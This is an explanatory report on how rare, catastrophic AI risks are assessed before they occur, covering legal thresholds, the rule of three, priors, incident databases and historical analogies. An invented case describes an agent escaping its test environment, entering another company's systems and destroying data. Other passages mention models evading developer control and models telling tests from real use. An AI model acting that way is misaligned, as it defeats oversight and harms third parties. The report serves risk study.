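# Assessing rare, severe risks from advanced AI before they occur

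## Rare, severe risks from AI and the terms used to assess them

Advanced AI systems might contribute to very large harms that have rarely or never happened. Researchers and lawmakers mostly focus on four. People could use AI to help carry out a biological attack, a chemical attack or a cyberattack, or developers could lose control of a system, so that it acts against their wishes and they cannot correct it or switch it off. Unlike car insurers, who can count past crashes, people assessing the risk of an AI catastrophe have almost no past cases to count, so they must reason from how the harm could come about.

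Laws in California, New York and the European Union require, or will soon require, the largest AI developers to assess rare, severe risks. The definitions in these laws also give the clearest idea of how large a harm is meant.

### How large a harm the laws mean

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act usually goes by its bill number, SB 53. It applies to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done at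 least one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The exact wording of the definition affects which harms count. Summaries often shorten the first outcome to "50 deaths", but 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so ten thousand separate AI-run frauds of $200,000 each (invented figures) would not count, even though the losses would total $2 billion. Harm from information that a model gives out does not count if people could find much the same information elsewhere, so an assessor has to work out what the model added.

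New York's legislature has since adopted nearly the same definition. The amended text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The threshold is a convention, which legislators changed within months, but it is useful because researchers have begun to share it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that his group took its definition of a major event from these laws.

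EU law uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no such number. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the EU's Code of Practice, lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk. The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on a model. Companies that sign the Code must always consider four such risks. Three match the harms above: weapons (including radiological and nuclear ones), cyber offence and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, which a test based on a single incident fits badly because it would often build up through many small influences.

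### What developers must assess

In California, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside assessors. It must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes much the same duties but requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither legislature prescribed a method of assessment or specified how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material".

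The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, dated July 10, 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), goes further on method. It gives developers one way to meet their binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write scenarios for each systemic risk (Measure 2.2), build on those scenarios to model the risk with methods that are at least "state of the art" (Measure 3.3), and estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).

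How demanding this is in practice depends on what counts as state of the art, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on that. The Code's glossary describes the phrase only as the forefront of research, governance and technology, and names no method that qualifies. Measure 3.4 also allows the result to be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". Two developers could therefore both comply and produce assessments that nobody can compare.

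As of early October 2026, no AI-caused event appears to have reached the size specified in the Californian and New York laws. A Harvard Gazette article that month treated the first large AI-enabled attack as still to come, and Casper knew of no major biological or chemical incident. The same article mentions that AI agents broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems during 2026, but gives no total for the damage. The judgement that no event has reached the legal size is based on press coverage and could be wrong, because victims do not always publish their losses and an attacker's use of a model may never come to light. California's first annual anonymised summary of reported incidents is due from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028.

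### An invented case

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that works through a task on its own using tools such as a web browser and a command line. The test environment is supposed to have no connection to outside networks. The agent finds one anyway, obtains a working login for an unrelated company, and enters that company's systems without permission. It changes and deletes data the business depends on. Nobody notices in time, and the damage exceeds $1 billion, although no one at the developer wanted any of this to happen.

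Such an event would probably meet the Californian definition both as a cyberattack without human oversight and as an escape from the developer's control. If the company lost $1.1 billion in destroyed systems and data while its shares lost $3 billion in value (both figures invented), only the $1.1 billion would count in New York. If the destroyed systems and data had been worth $900 million, the event would have fallen below New York's threshold despite the larger loss to shareholders.

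An assessor, then, might have to estimate the chance that this developer's agents cause such an event within the next year.

### Three questions that define a risk

The standard definition of risk in engineering comes from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who proposed in 1981 that an analyst should answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? How bad would it be? Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry the definition over to AI. Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets:

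R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

For the agent's break-in, a very short list might look like this. Every number in it is invented.

| What can go wrong | Chance per year | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets in; staff lock it out within hours | 1 in 50 | $2 million |
| The agent gets in and destroys a month of data | 1 in 500 | $100 million |
| The agent gets in and destroys the data and the backups | 1 in 10,000 | $1.1 billion |

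People often reduce such a list to one number by multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the results, which here gives $40,000 + $200,000 + $110,000, or $350,000 a year. This average is correct but describes the risk poorly. A developer could pay $350,000 every year without noticing, while a single billion-dollar event might bankrupt the victim. The full list also shows the worst row separately, which matters because that row supplies less than a third of the average but is the only one that reaches the legal size.

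The Code's measures follow the same pattern. The scenarios and risk modelling address what could go wrong, and the estimates of probability and severity address how likely it is and how bad it would be. The list of scenarios is the weak point because it can include only what somebody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but developers of general-purpose AI cannot.

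### From hazard to harm

A **hazard** is something able to cause harm. In the invented case, it is the agent's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Developers publish many test results on such skills. Touzet and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk and that a score is only one input to a risk estimate, though readers easily mistake a high score for a high risk. An agent with excellent hacking skills but no network connection will not break into anything. The Code's list of risk sources reflects this by including, alongside capabilities, a model's tendencies, such as acting without regard to the law, and its circumstances, such as the tools it can access and how closely people supervise it.

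A **scenario** is a stated sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. An example is "The agent leaves the test environment, obtains a login, enters the company's systems, and deletes the backups before anyone notices." For each step, an analyst can ask whether it is possible, how often it has happened, and what would prevent it. "AI causes a cyber disaster" is not yet a scenario, because it doesn't include steps that anyone could look for evidence about.

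A **threat model** is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, against which target and past which defences. Usage varies and can mislead. Touzet and colleagues use the term for cases with an adversary who means to do harm. The Code's drafters wrote "risk modelling" instead, because "threat model" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The wider sense suits AI better. In the invented case, the agent takes the place of the attacker and no human intends harm.

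**Exposure** is the amount of activity in which the harm could have occurred. An airline might measure it in flights, and an AI developer in agent runs, hours of operation or queries to a model. If an agent can escape only when it has network tools, even a million runs without those tools add nothing to the relevant exposure.

The probabilities in the list also mix two kinds of uncertainty. One is **chance variation**, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty. Even someone who knew that the agent escapes in exactly one run in a thousand could not tell whether it would escape in the next run. The other is **epistemic uncertainty**, or lack of knowledge. The true rate might be one in a thousand or one in a million, and nobody knows which. More testing can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

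Uncertainty about AI risks comes mainly from a lack of knowledge. Touzet and colleagues trace this to the shortage of historical data, outside researchers' limited access to models, and the way developers make these systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers to fit data, so developers have no design they can use to predict how a model will behave, and its behavior in the laboratory may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

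The distinction also affects how risk adds up over time. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of a serious break-in is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% (invented numbers). The average, 5.05%, is the right figure for a single year. Over ten years, a known and constant yearly chance of 5.05% would give about a 40% probability of at least one break-in. Calculating the ten-year probability separately for 0.1% and 10%, then averaging the results, gives about 33%. The second method is correct here because the analyst doesn't know which rate applies to the agent, but whichever it is applies in all ten years.

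### Counting crashes and analysing meltdowns

Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. To estimate the risk of driving, an analyst divides the number of deaths by the distance driven (the exposure) to get a rate. This method, called **observed-frequency analysis**, estimates how likely an event is by counting how often it has happened. It works well for cars because there are many cases and next year's traffic will resemble this year's. Analysts can find errors in the estimate by comparing it with the next year's figures.

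Engineers had no such supply of reactor meltdowns to study. For the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, they split a severe accident into smaller events that they could observe, gave each a probability, and combined these into a probability for the whole accident. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of this kind of analysis. Such **prospective analysis** estimates or bounds a risk from how the harm could come about, without waiting for cases. The engineers could still use records of smaller failures, even though they could not count meltdowns. However, mistakes take longer to discover with this method, and an analyst who overlooks a way a meltdown could happen may not learn of it for decades.

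The invented break-in is much more like the reactor than the car, because there are no billion-dollar cases to count and divide by the number of agent runs. But a developer can observe how often its agents try to leave a test environment, and security teams can measure how often they catch an intruder before he reaches the backups. It is much harder to observe how often all the defences would fail in the same incident.

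## What a record without a catastrophe can show

Suppose the developer in the invented case has run agents for three years without any of them causing a billion-dollar break-in. Its managers might offer this record as evidence that the risk is small. It is only weak evidence, because three years without such a break-in are compatible with a rate of disaster that nobody would accept.

### The rule of three

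Imagine an event that has the same unknown probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials and has not happened in any of them. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually ask which p would make the clean run a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

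p ≈ 3/n

Under the **rule of three**, if no events occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a journal reports a complication rate of zero, provided that n is above 30. At n = 30 the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, and the gap narrows as n grows. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, used the rule to calculate that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

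The result is a ceiling, not an estimate. The true rate may be far below 3/n, or zero.

The same reasoning applies to time. If break-ins happen at a steady average rate, T years without one put the ceiling on that rate at 3/T a year, so three clean years lower the ceiling only to one a year. A developer whose agents caused a billion-dollar break-in once a year on average would still have a 5% chance of getting through three years without one. Lowering the ceiling to one in 100 years would take 300 clean years.

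Pooling the records of 100 developers, each with three years free of catastrophe, gives 300 catastrophe-free years, but they count as 300 years of evidence only if the developers resemble one another and their failures are independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, notes that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments. A flaw in one of those models could affect a large share of the pooled developers at once, so their combined record may be much weaker evidence than 300 independent years would be.

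*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events: how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three deals only with the first question and assumes that the researchers would have found any harm that occurred.

### A best estimate, and how much of it comes from the record

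Someone deciding how much to spend on backups needs a best estimate as well as a ceiling. Bayesian statistics supplies one. The analyst starts with a prior, which spreads plausibility over the possible rates before anyone looks at the record, and then updates it. A common type of prior for rates (the gamma distribution) works as if the analyst had already seen *a* events in *b* years. After T further years without an event, the average estimate is

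a / (b + T)

The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for analysts who want to assume as little as possible. It is equivalent to having seen half an event in zero years (a = 0.5, b = 0), so after three years without a billion-dollar break-in, the estimate is 0.5/3, or about 0.17 a year, which is one every six years. Other priors give very different estimates from the same three years. The last two priors in this table are invented.

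| Prior | a | b | Estimate after three clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally plausible | 1 | 0 | 0.33 a year |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 a year |
| Analyst who expected one event in 10 years | 1 | 10 | 0.077 a year |
| Analyst who expected one event in 100 years | 1 | 100 | 0.0097 a year |

The highest estimate is about 34 times the lowest. The analyst in the bottom row started at 0.0100 a year and ended at 0.0097, so her estimate almost entirely reflects what she believed before seeing the record. It could still be the best of the four if she had good reasons for that belief, but those reasons would have to come from something other than the three clean years.

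Even the first two priors, both attempts at neutrality, differ by a factor of two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends that analysts put everything they know into the prior: "It is better to be candid than conservative". The paper also warns against using the 95% ceiling as a cautious estimate in further calculations. One problem with doing so, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains, is that the pessimism compounds.

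Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees no escapes in 300 agent runs and no missed intruders in 300 security drills. The 95% ceiling on each failure rate is about 1%, and multiplying the two ceilings gives 1 in 10,000 for an escape that security staff also miss. If every rate was equally plausible before testing, each ceiling has a 5% chance of being too low, but their product has less than a 1% chance. The developer has unintentionally been more cautious about the two-step accident than about either step alone. If it then compares this product with a 95% ceiling for a one-step accident, it may spend its money on preventing the wrong accident.

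### When exposure grows

The calculations so far assumed that every year was alike, which is badly wrong for AI agents. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's exposure (here, agent runs with network access) grows eightfold every year. If the first year's exposure is 1 unit, the three clean years total 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 units, and next year will add 512.

The rule of three now limits the rate to 3/73 per unit of exposure, which allows up to 21 expected break-ins over next year's 512 units. The same record had seemed to limit the developer to one a year, so it rules out very little about next year. The Jeffreys estimate also rises, from 0.17 break-ins to 3.5.

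Suppose the true rate is 1/512 per unit, which would produce one break-in next year on average. The chance of no break-ins in the previous three years is then about 87%, so a developer about to have a disaster would probably have no earlier break-ins on record.

While exposure grows eightfold a year, additional clean years don't lower the ceiling on expected events. Each new year contains about seven times as much exposure as all earlier years combined, so the ceiling for the coming year stays near 21. It falls only when growth slows. If exposure doubled each year instead, the ceiling for the fourth year, after three clean ones, would be about 3.4.

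Use of advanced AI has grown fast enough for this to matter. Trout and colleagues built an index of that use from figures such as active users, computing volume and business spending. It rose by roughly 350% a year between 2023 and 2025, a 4.5-fold increase each year. Growth at that rate would put the developer's ceiling at about 11 expected break-ins.

The agents also change. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. An agent run in the third year can therefore do more damage than one run in the first, so the two runs are not repeats of the same trial. The later agent may also have better safeguards, in which case an estimate of the danger based on the early runs would be too high. An analyst cannot tell from a clean record which effect is larger.

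### Why short records mislead about average losses

A record with many losses can also give a bad estimate of the average loss when losses have a **heavy tail**, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total.

A hypothetical $100 billion loss with a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year adds $500 million to the yearly expected loss ($100 billion ÷ 200). Averaging losses over a 20-year record cannot produce that figure. There is about a 90% chance, (199/200)²⁰, that the record doesn't contain the loss, and the average would then put its contribution at zero. If the record does contain the loss, it will usually appear once, and the average would put its contribution at $5 billion a year, which is ten times too high. By the rule of three, a record would have to cover about 600 years (3 × 200) to have a 95% chance of containing even one such loss.

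Losses from real disasters can differ by a factor of more than 130. Trout and colleagues put US losses at roughly $150 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and $20 trillion for COVID-19, both in 2026 dollars. An average of US losses from 2000 to 2019 would include the attacks but miss the pandemic.

It is less clear that losses from AI have a heavy tail. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst cases are growing. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. A few lawsuits are weak evidence for the shape of a distribution, and Trout and colleagues claim only that losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control extreme risks. But an insurer cannot wait for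 proof, because a heavy tail can undermine the benefit of selling more policies, which ordinarily makes total losses more predictable. If the tail is heavy enough, one claim can exceed all the premiums, and each new policy adds more exposure to that claim than income to pay for it.

### From a harm to a database entry

The rule of three assumes that the analyst would know if the event had happened. For AI incidents, that knowledge comes mostly from public databases, which volunteers and software compile from news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six filters that an incident must pass to get into one. Here they are, applied to the invented break-in:

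- **Detection.** Somebody must notice the harm. The company finds that its data has gone.
- **Attribution.** Somebody must recognise that an AI system was involved. Investigators who find only a stolen login may blame a human intruder.
- **Recording.** A record must exist and survive. The agent may have deleted the logs along with everything else.
- **Disclosure.** Somebody with access to the record must report it. The company's lawyers may advise against this.
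- **Capture.** The database must pick up the report, which is less likely if it appears only in a trade publication in another language.
- **Scope.** The report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

The losses at each filter multiply, so if 70% of incidents passed each one (an invented figure), about 12% would pass all six. Three years with no recorded incidents would then support an upper bound of about 8.5 incidents a year on the true rate, rather than one. Coverage matters in crime surveys for the same reason. *Missing data as data* points out that a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries has better evidence that burglary is rare than a city where only 10% have answered.

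A billion-dollar loss would pass some of these filters easily, since a large company can hardly hide one. Attribution is the filter most likely to stop it. The filters are much more likely to stop smaller, more private harms, as an example from Mengesha and colleagues shows. They looked for conversations in 2024 in which American users sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database, a large public collection. From figures that OpenAI has published about its own users, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations that year. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots and users behave like OpenAI's, but even a large error would not close the gap.

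The databases also count different things. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database in mid-2026, and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor also held 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm. People submit and edit the AI Incident Database's entries. Software compiles the OECD's from news articles, and may log one event twice if the articles appear more than four days apart. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates and reports without actual harm from these two databases and a third, leaving 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

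Companies contribute very little to these collections. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of the incidents to the securities filings of the listed companies involved, and found that the filings reported fewer than 2% of them. This is a narrow test, because securities filings exist to inform investors, and it leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. But official responses to incidents are also rare. In 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging responses from the systems' developers and users, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found them for only 5.8% of the incidents added since.

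McGregor (2026), the database's founder, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that legal liability discourages companies from describing their systems' failures. If a company writes an honest account of how its system hurt someone, the victim's lawyers can demand that account in court. The companies that know most about a failure therefore have the strongest reason not to describe it.

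### Missing denominators

Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate, which requires dividing the count by exposure. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that self-driving cars are the one area of AI where both figures largely exist. American operators must report certain crashes to a federal regulator, and the industry publishes the miles driven.

Adjusting for miles driven makes a large difference. Mengesha and colleagues found that self-driving car crashes with injury or property damage nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the miles driven more than tripled, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4. The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate, based on the average of two figures for one company's share of all driving. Using either figure alone would put the 2025 rate at roughly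 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

Elsewhere the denominator is missing or disputed. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, or how many job applications an AI system rejects. In hospitals, Santoro sees at least three possible denominators: every output of the model, every decision a clinician makes in response to an output, or every patient visit during which an AI system is running. The same injuries would give a different rate under each.

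Intentional harm is even harder to assess. The cyberattack example in Mengesha and colleagues' study is the closest to the invented break-in. They tried to find out whether AI-assisted data breaches at large financial firms were becoming more common. In a widely used annual survey, the number of breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while the total for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations supplied data. For the denominator, they needed the number of attacks, including failed ones, which attackers do not disclose. They concluded that the public evidence could not show even the direction of the trend.

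A developer assessing its own agents is better placed than these outsiders because it can count the runs in which its agents had network access.

### What media attention does to the counts

Because the databases draw on news, their counts rise and fall with journalists' interest. Trout and colleagues describe two opposite effects. When AI is in the headlines, reporters cover more of its failures, so recorded incidents rise along with use even if the systems are no more dangerous. As AI becomes routine, reporters stop covering failures that would once have been news, and the count falls behind the actual number. They suspect that the second effect is now much larger, but they haven't measured either directly.

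A single article can also dominate a year's data. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching chatbot incidents in the AI Incident Database. They used software to estimate the number of harms in each, which gave a total between about 10,000 and 110,000. Nearly all of that came from two entries that summarised a broad problem instead of describing one event.

The best available trend comes from Trout and colleagues, who compared an index of AI usage with an index of incidents. The incident index combined database entries, lawsuits, and the cases of misuse that OpenAI and Anthropic reported or acted on. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but usage grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. The rate still fell in 44 of 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two of the data sources. This is evidence that routine use of AI has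 become safer. But the incident index mixes harms that happened with harms that companies prevented, and the trend has only three yearly data points. As Trout and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't measure the size of the losses. The rate could therefore fall even while the worst possible incident became much more severe.

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, and these reports have the same gaps as AI incident databases. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises companies not to use the rate of such reports as the frequency of a side effect. For a side effect that never appeared in the trials and was discovered only afterwards, the guidance instead recommends applying the rule of three to the number of patients in the trials.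 This can make the official frequency of a very rare side effect much higher than the true one. Regulators accept that error because the number of patients in a trial is at least known.

### Disasters that leave no observers

A disaster that killed everyone could not appear in any human record, because nobody would be left to record it. The argument is that people looking back would find no extinction whether the yearly chance was one in a million or one in a hundred, so they cannot use the clean record to tell which chance is correct. Some philosophers call this effect the anthropic shadow.

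The usual reply is that survival was never guaranteed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two worlds are equally likely at the start. One is safe, and in the other humanity has a 50% chance of dying out each century. After five centuries, humanity is certain to have survived in the safe world but has only about a 3% chance of having survived in the dangerous one. People who find themselves alive therefore have good reason to think they live in the safe world. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

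The disagreement is about whether people may use their own existence as evidence or must take it for granted before they start reasoning. It makes no difference for most of the harms that lawmakers have in mind, because people would survive to record a break-in that costs $1 billion or an attack that kills 51 people. It could matter for human extinction through loss of control over AI, but the past is already a poor guide to that risk because exposure is growing and highly capable systems have existed for only a few years.

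### What incident data do well

Incident data are most useful when harms are frequent and thoroughly investigated. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential claims and drew lessons from them about safer practice. Patient deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other things changed too, but Trout and colleagues report that the pooling of claims is widely seen as a major cause. AI incident databases rarely contain such detail, because news reports seldom explain the technical causes. Richards and colleagues mention one exception, the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published their findings, and a researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from them.

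Incomplete counts can also show a trend if the share of incidents they miss stays the same. If a database records 10% of incidents in each of two years, the ratio between the years is still correct. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this assumption when they compare two periods, and they treat the recorded number as a minimum for the actual harm. The assumption is harder to justify when media interest is changing quickly, so an analyst should check it for each type of harm.

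For rare and severe risks, the databases are probably most useful for the variety of events they record, which can fill gaps in an assessor's list of scenarios. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents by who suffered, what the harm was and how it came about. They warn that their figures probably do not reflect true frequencies, and that harms which build up slowly seldom appear. But they found a type of harm missing from the earlier classifications they had reviewed, "overburdening ecosystems". They also found that most incidents hurt people other than the system's user. An assessor who had considered only risks to customers would have missed the victim in the invented break-in, a company that had never dealt with the developer.

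Incidents can also show that something is possible. One well-documented case of an agent leaving a closed test environment is enough to show that agents can do so, even if few such cases reach a database. Many of these cases will have caused little damage, and engineers have methods for learning from such near misses.

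## Whether to analyse a harm before it has happened

Three clean years tell the developer in the invented case little about the chance of a billion-dollar break-in. It can wait for a longer record, or it can try to work out now how such a break-in would happen and what would stop it. The argument for not waiting has three premises:

1. **The harm may be irreversible.** A company that goes bankrupt after losing its data and backups cannot use what it has learned.
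2. **Defences take time to build.** Moving backups off the main network may take months, and a new law usually takes longer.
3. **Evidence arrives late.** By the time there are enough cases to count, the harm has already happened several times.

If all three premises are true, people who wait for cases will start building defences after the first disaster. If one is false, waiting can be sensible. An airline whose chatbot invents a refund policy can repay the customer and correct the chatbot, so it loses little by waiting for complaints.

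Governments face the same choice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the **evidence dilemma** in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Developers also keep much of what they know private, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. Waiting for conclusive evidence could therefore leave society unprotected, but acting too early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures. The dilemma is a good reason to analyse early, but it doesn't settle whether to act early, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

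Disputes about prospective analysis tend to run together three claims:

- The analysis is useful, because it reveals scenarios and defences that people would otherwise miss.
- The numbers it produces are reliable.
- Those numbers justify costly policy, such as restricting the development of AI.

The three premises support only the claim that the analysis is useful. An engineer who thinks through a break-in may discover that the backups are unprotected, even if she overestimates the chance of a break-in tenfold.

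### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992, most American insurers estimated their hurricane losses from past claims, which were reassuringly low. No disaster anywhere had cost insurers more than $1 billion until Hurricane Hugo in 1989, according to Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for the modelling firm AIR. No major hurricane had hit Florida for 17 years. Meanwhile, the population density of the southeast Atlantic coast had risen by 75% in two decades, so the old claims came from a coast with much less property to destroy. Insurers were not tracking how much property they covered there, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016).

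Karen Clark had founded AIR in 1987 to estimate losses differently. Her model simulated many possible storms, including ones that had never occurred, and calculated the damage each would do to the buildings currently in its path. By 1992 its catalogue included Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion. Clark later told Business Insurance that people in the industry had thought the worst case was about $7 billion, and that most of them didn't believe the models.

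Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on August 24, 1992. Within hours, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Clark recalled in Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022) that one client bet her five pounds that losses would not exceed $6 billion. They reached $15.5 billion, and the storm contributed to the failure of 11 insurers. Clark wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992) that Andrew was "not a rare event". Its winds were about as strong as Hugo's, but it hit a single county with more than half as many people as all of South Carolina, which Hugo had hit.

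Insurers then adopted simulation widely. Much of this history comes from Clark and AIR, who were selling models, but the losses and insolvencies are not in dispute. These events are strong evidence that the analysis was useful, because it showed that insurers could lose several times more than they had planned for.

They are weaker evidence that its numbers were reliable. AIR made its $13 billion estimate after the storm had landed, which tested the model's damage calculations but not its estimate of how often such storms occur. Frequency is much harder to check, as the industry found after the severe hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. Three modelling firms released "near-term" models that initially put average losses for the next few years some 35% to 40% above the long-term average. Clark, who by then ran another firm, compared these with what happened. The models had implied insured losses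 of $60 billion to $68 billion for 2006 to 2010, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011), and they overshot by as much as $53 billion. Clark concluded, in a report quoted by Pielke (2011), that the models had shown no skill at projecting near-term losses. One of the firms, RMS, told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that its model gave average yearly probabilities and was never meant to predict five particular years.

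RMS had a point. *Near-Term Models Are Overestimating Insured Damages* (Canadian Underwriter, 2010) puts the long-term average at about $10 billion a year, which implies $50 billion over the five years. Actual losses were about $15 billion, so the long-term average also overestimated them, by about $35 billion. Five years of hurricanes are too few to show whether the yearly risk has risen by 40%, so insurers who paid for the near-term models could not tell, during the years the models covered, whether the higher numbers were correct.

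### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

There were several estimates of the highest tsunami that might hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's operator, TEPCO, first used records of past tsunamis, as was common practice. The table's figures come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), an American study of the disaster.

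| Date | Basis | Height above local sea-level standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Tsunami from the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Engineers' method that started from historical records | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the plant | Waves up to 10.2 m; flooding up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a repeat of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
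| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| March 11, 2011 | The actual tsunami | Flooding up to 15.5 m |

The tsunami of 869 left deposits that geologists could still find, and in 2001 researchers suggested that tsunamis of that size might recur every 800 to 1,100 years. If one comes every 1,000 years on average, several decades of measurements will probably include none, yet a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4% chance of being hit by one.

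TEPCO raised some of its seawater pumps after the 2002 and 2009 estimates. After the much higher estimates of 2008, it built no extra protection that the National Research Council's committee knew of. TEPCO staff told the committee that nobody had recorded an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off that stretch of coast, that neither the engineers' society nor the government expected a large tsunami to start there, and that the source of the 869 tsunami was still uncertain. The company asked the engineers' society for a review, which was expected to take about three years. Before the review was finished, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators, batteries and pumps, and three reactor cores suffered severe damage.

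The 2008 figure should not count as a successful prediction. The close match was partly luck, since the trial assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake and the real one measured 9.0. TEPCO also had grounds for doubting the number. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, the company later described the calculation as a trial that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of where the wave would start.

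But some useful responses did not require an exact number. Raising the generators and batteries, sealing entrances against water or placing spare equipment on higher ground would have been less disruptive than building a new harbour wall. The National Research Council warns that these steps might not have saved the plant, although they might have reduced flood damage and given the operators more time. The Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake and was hit by a 13-metre tsunami, but it stood 14.8 metres above the local reference level, and all three of its reactors shut down safely.

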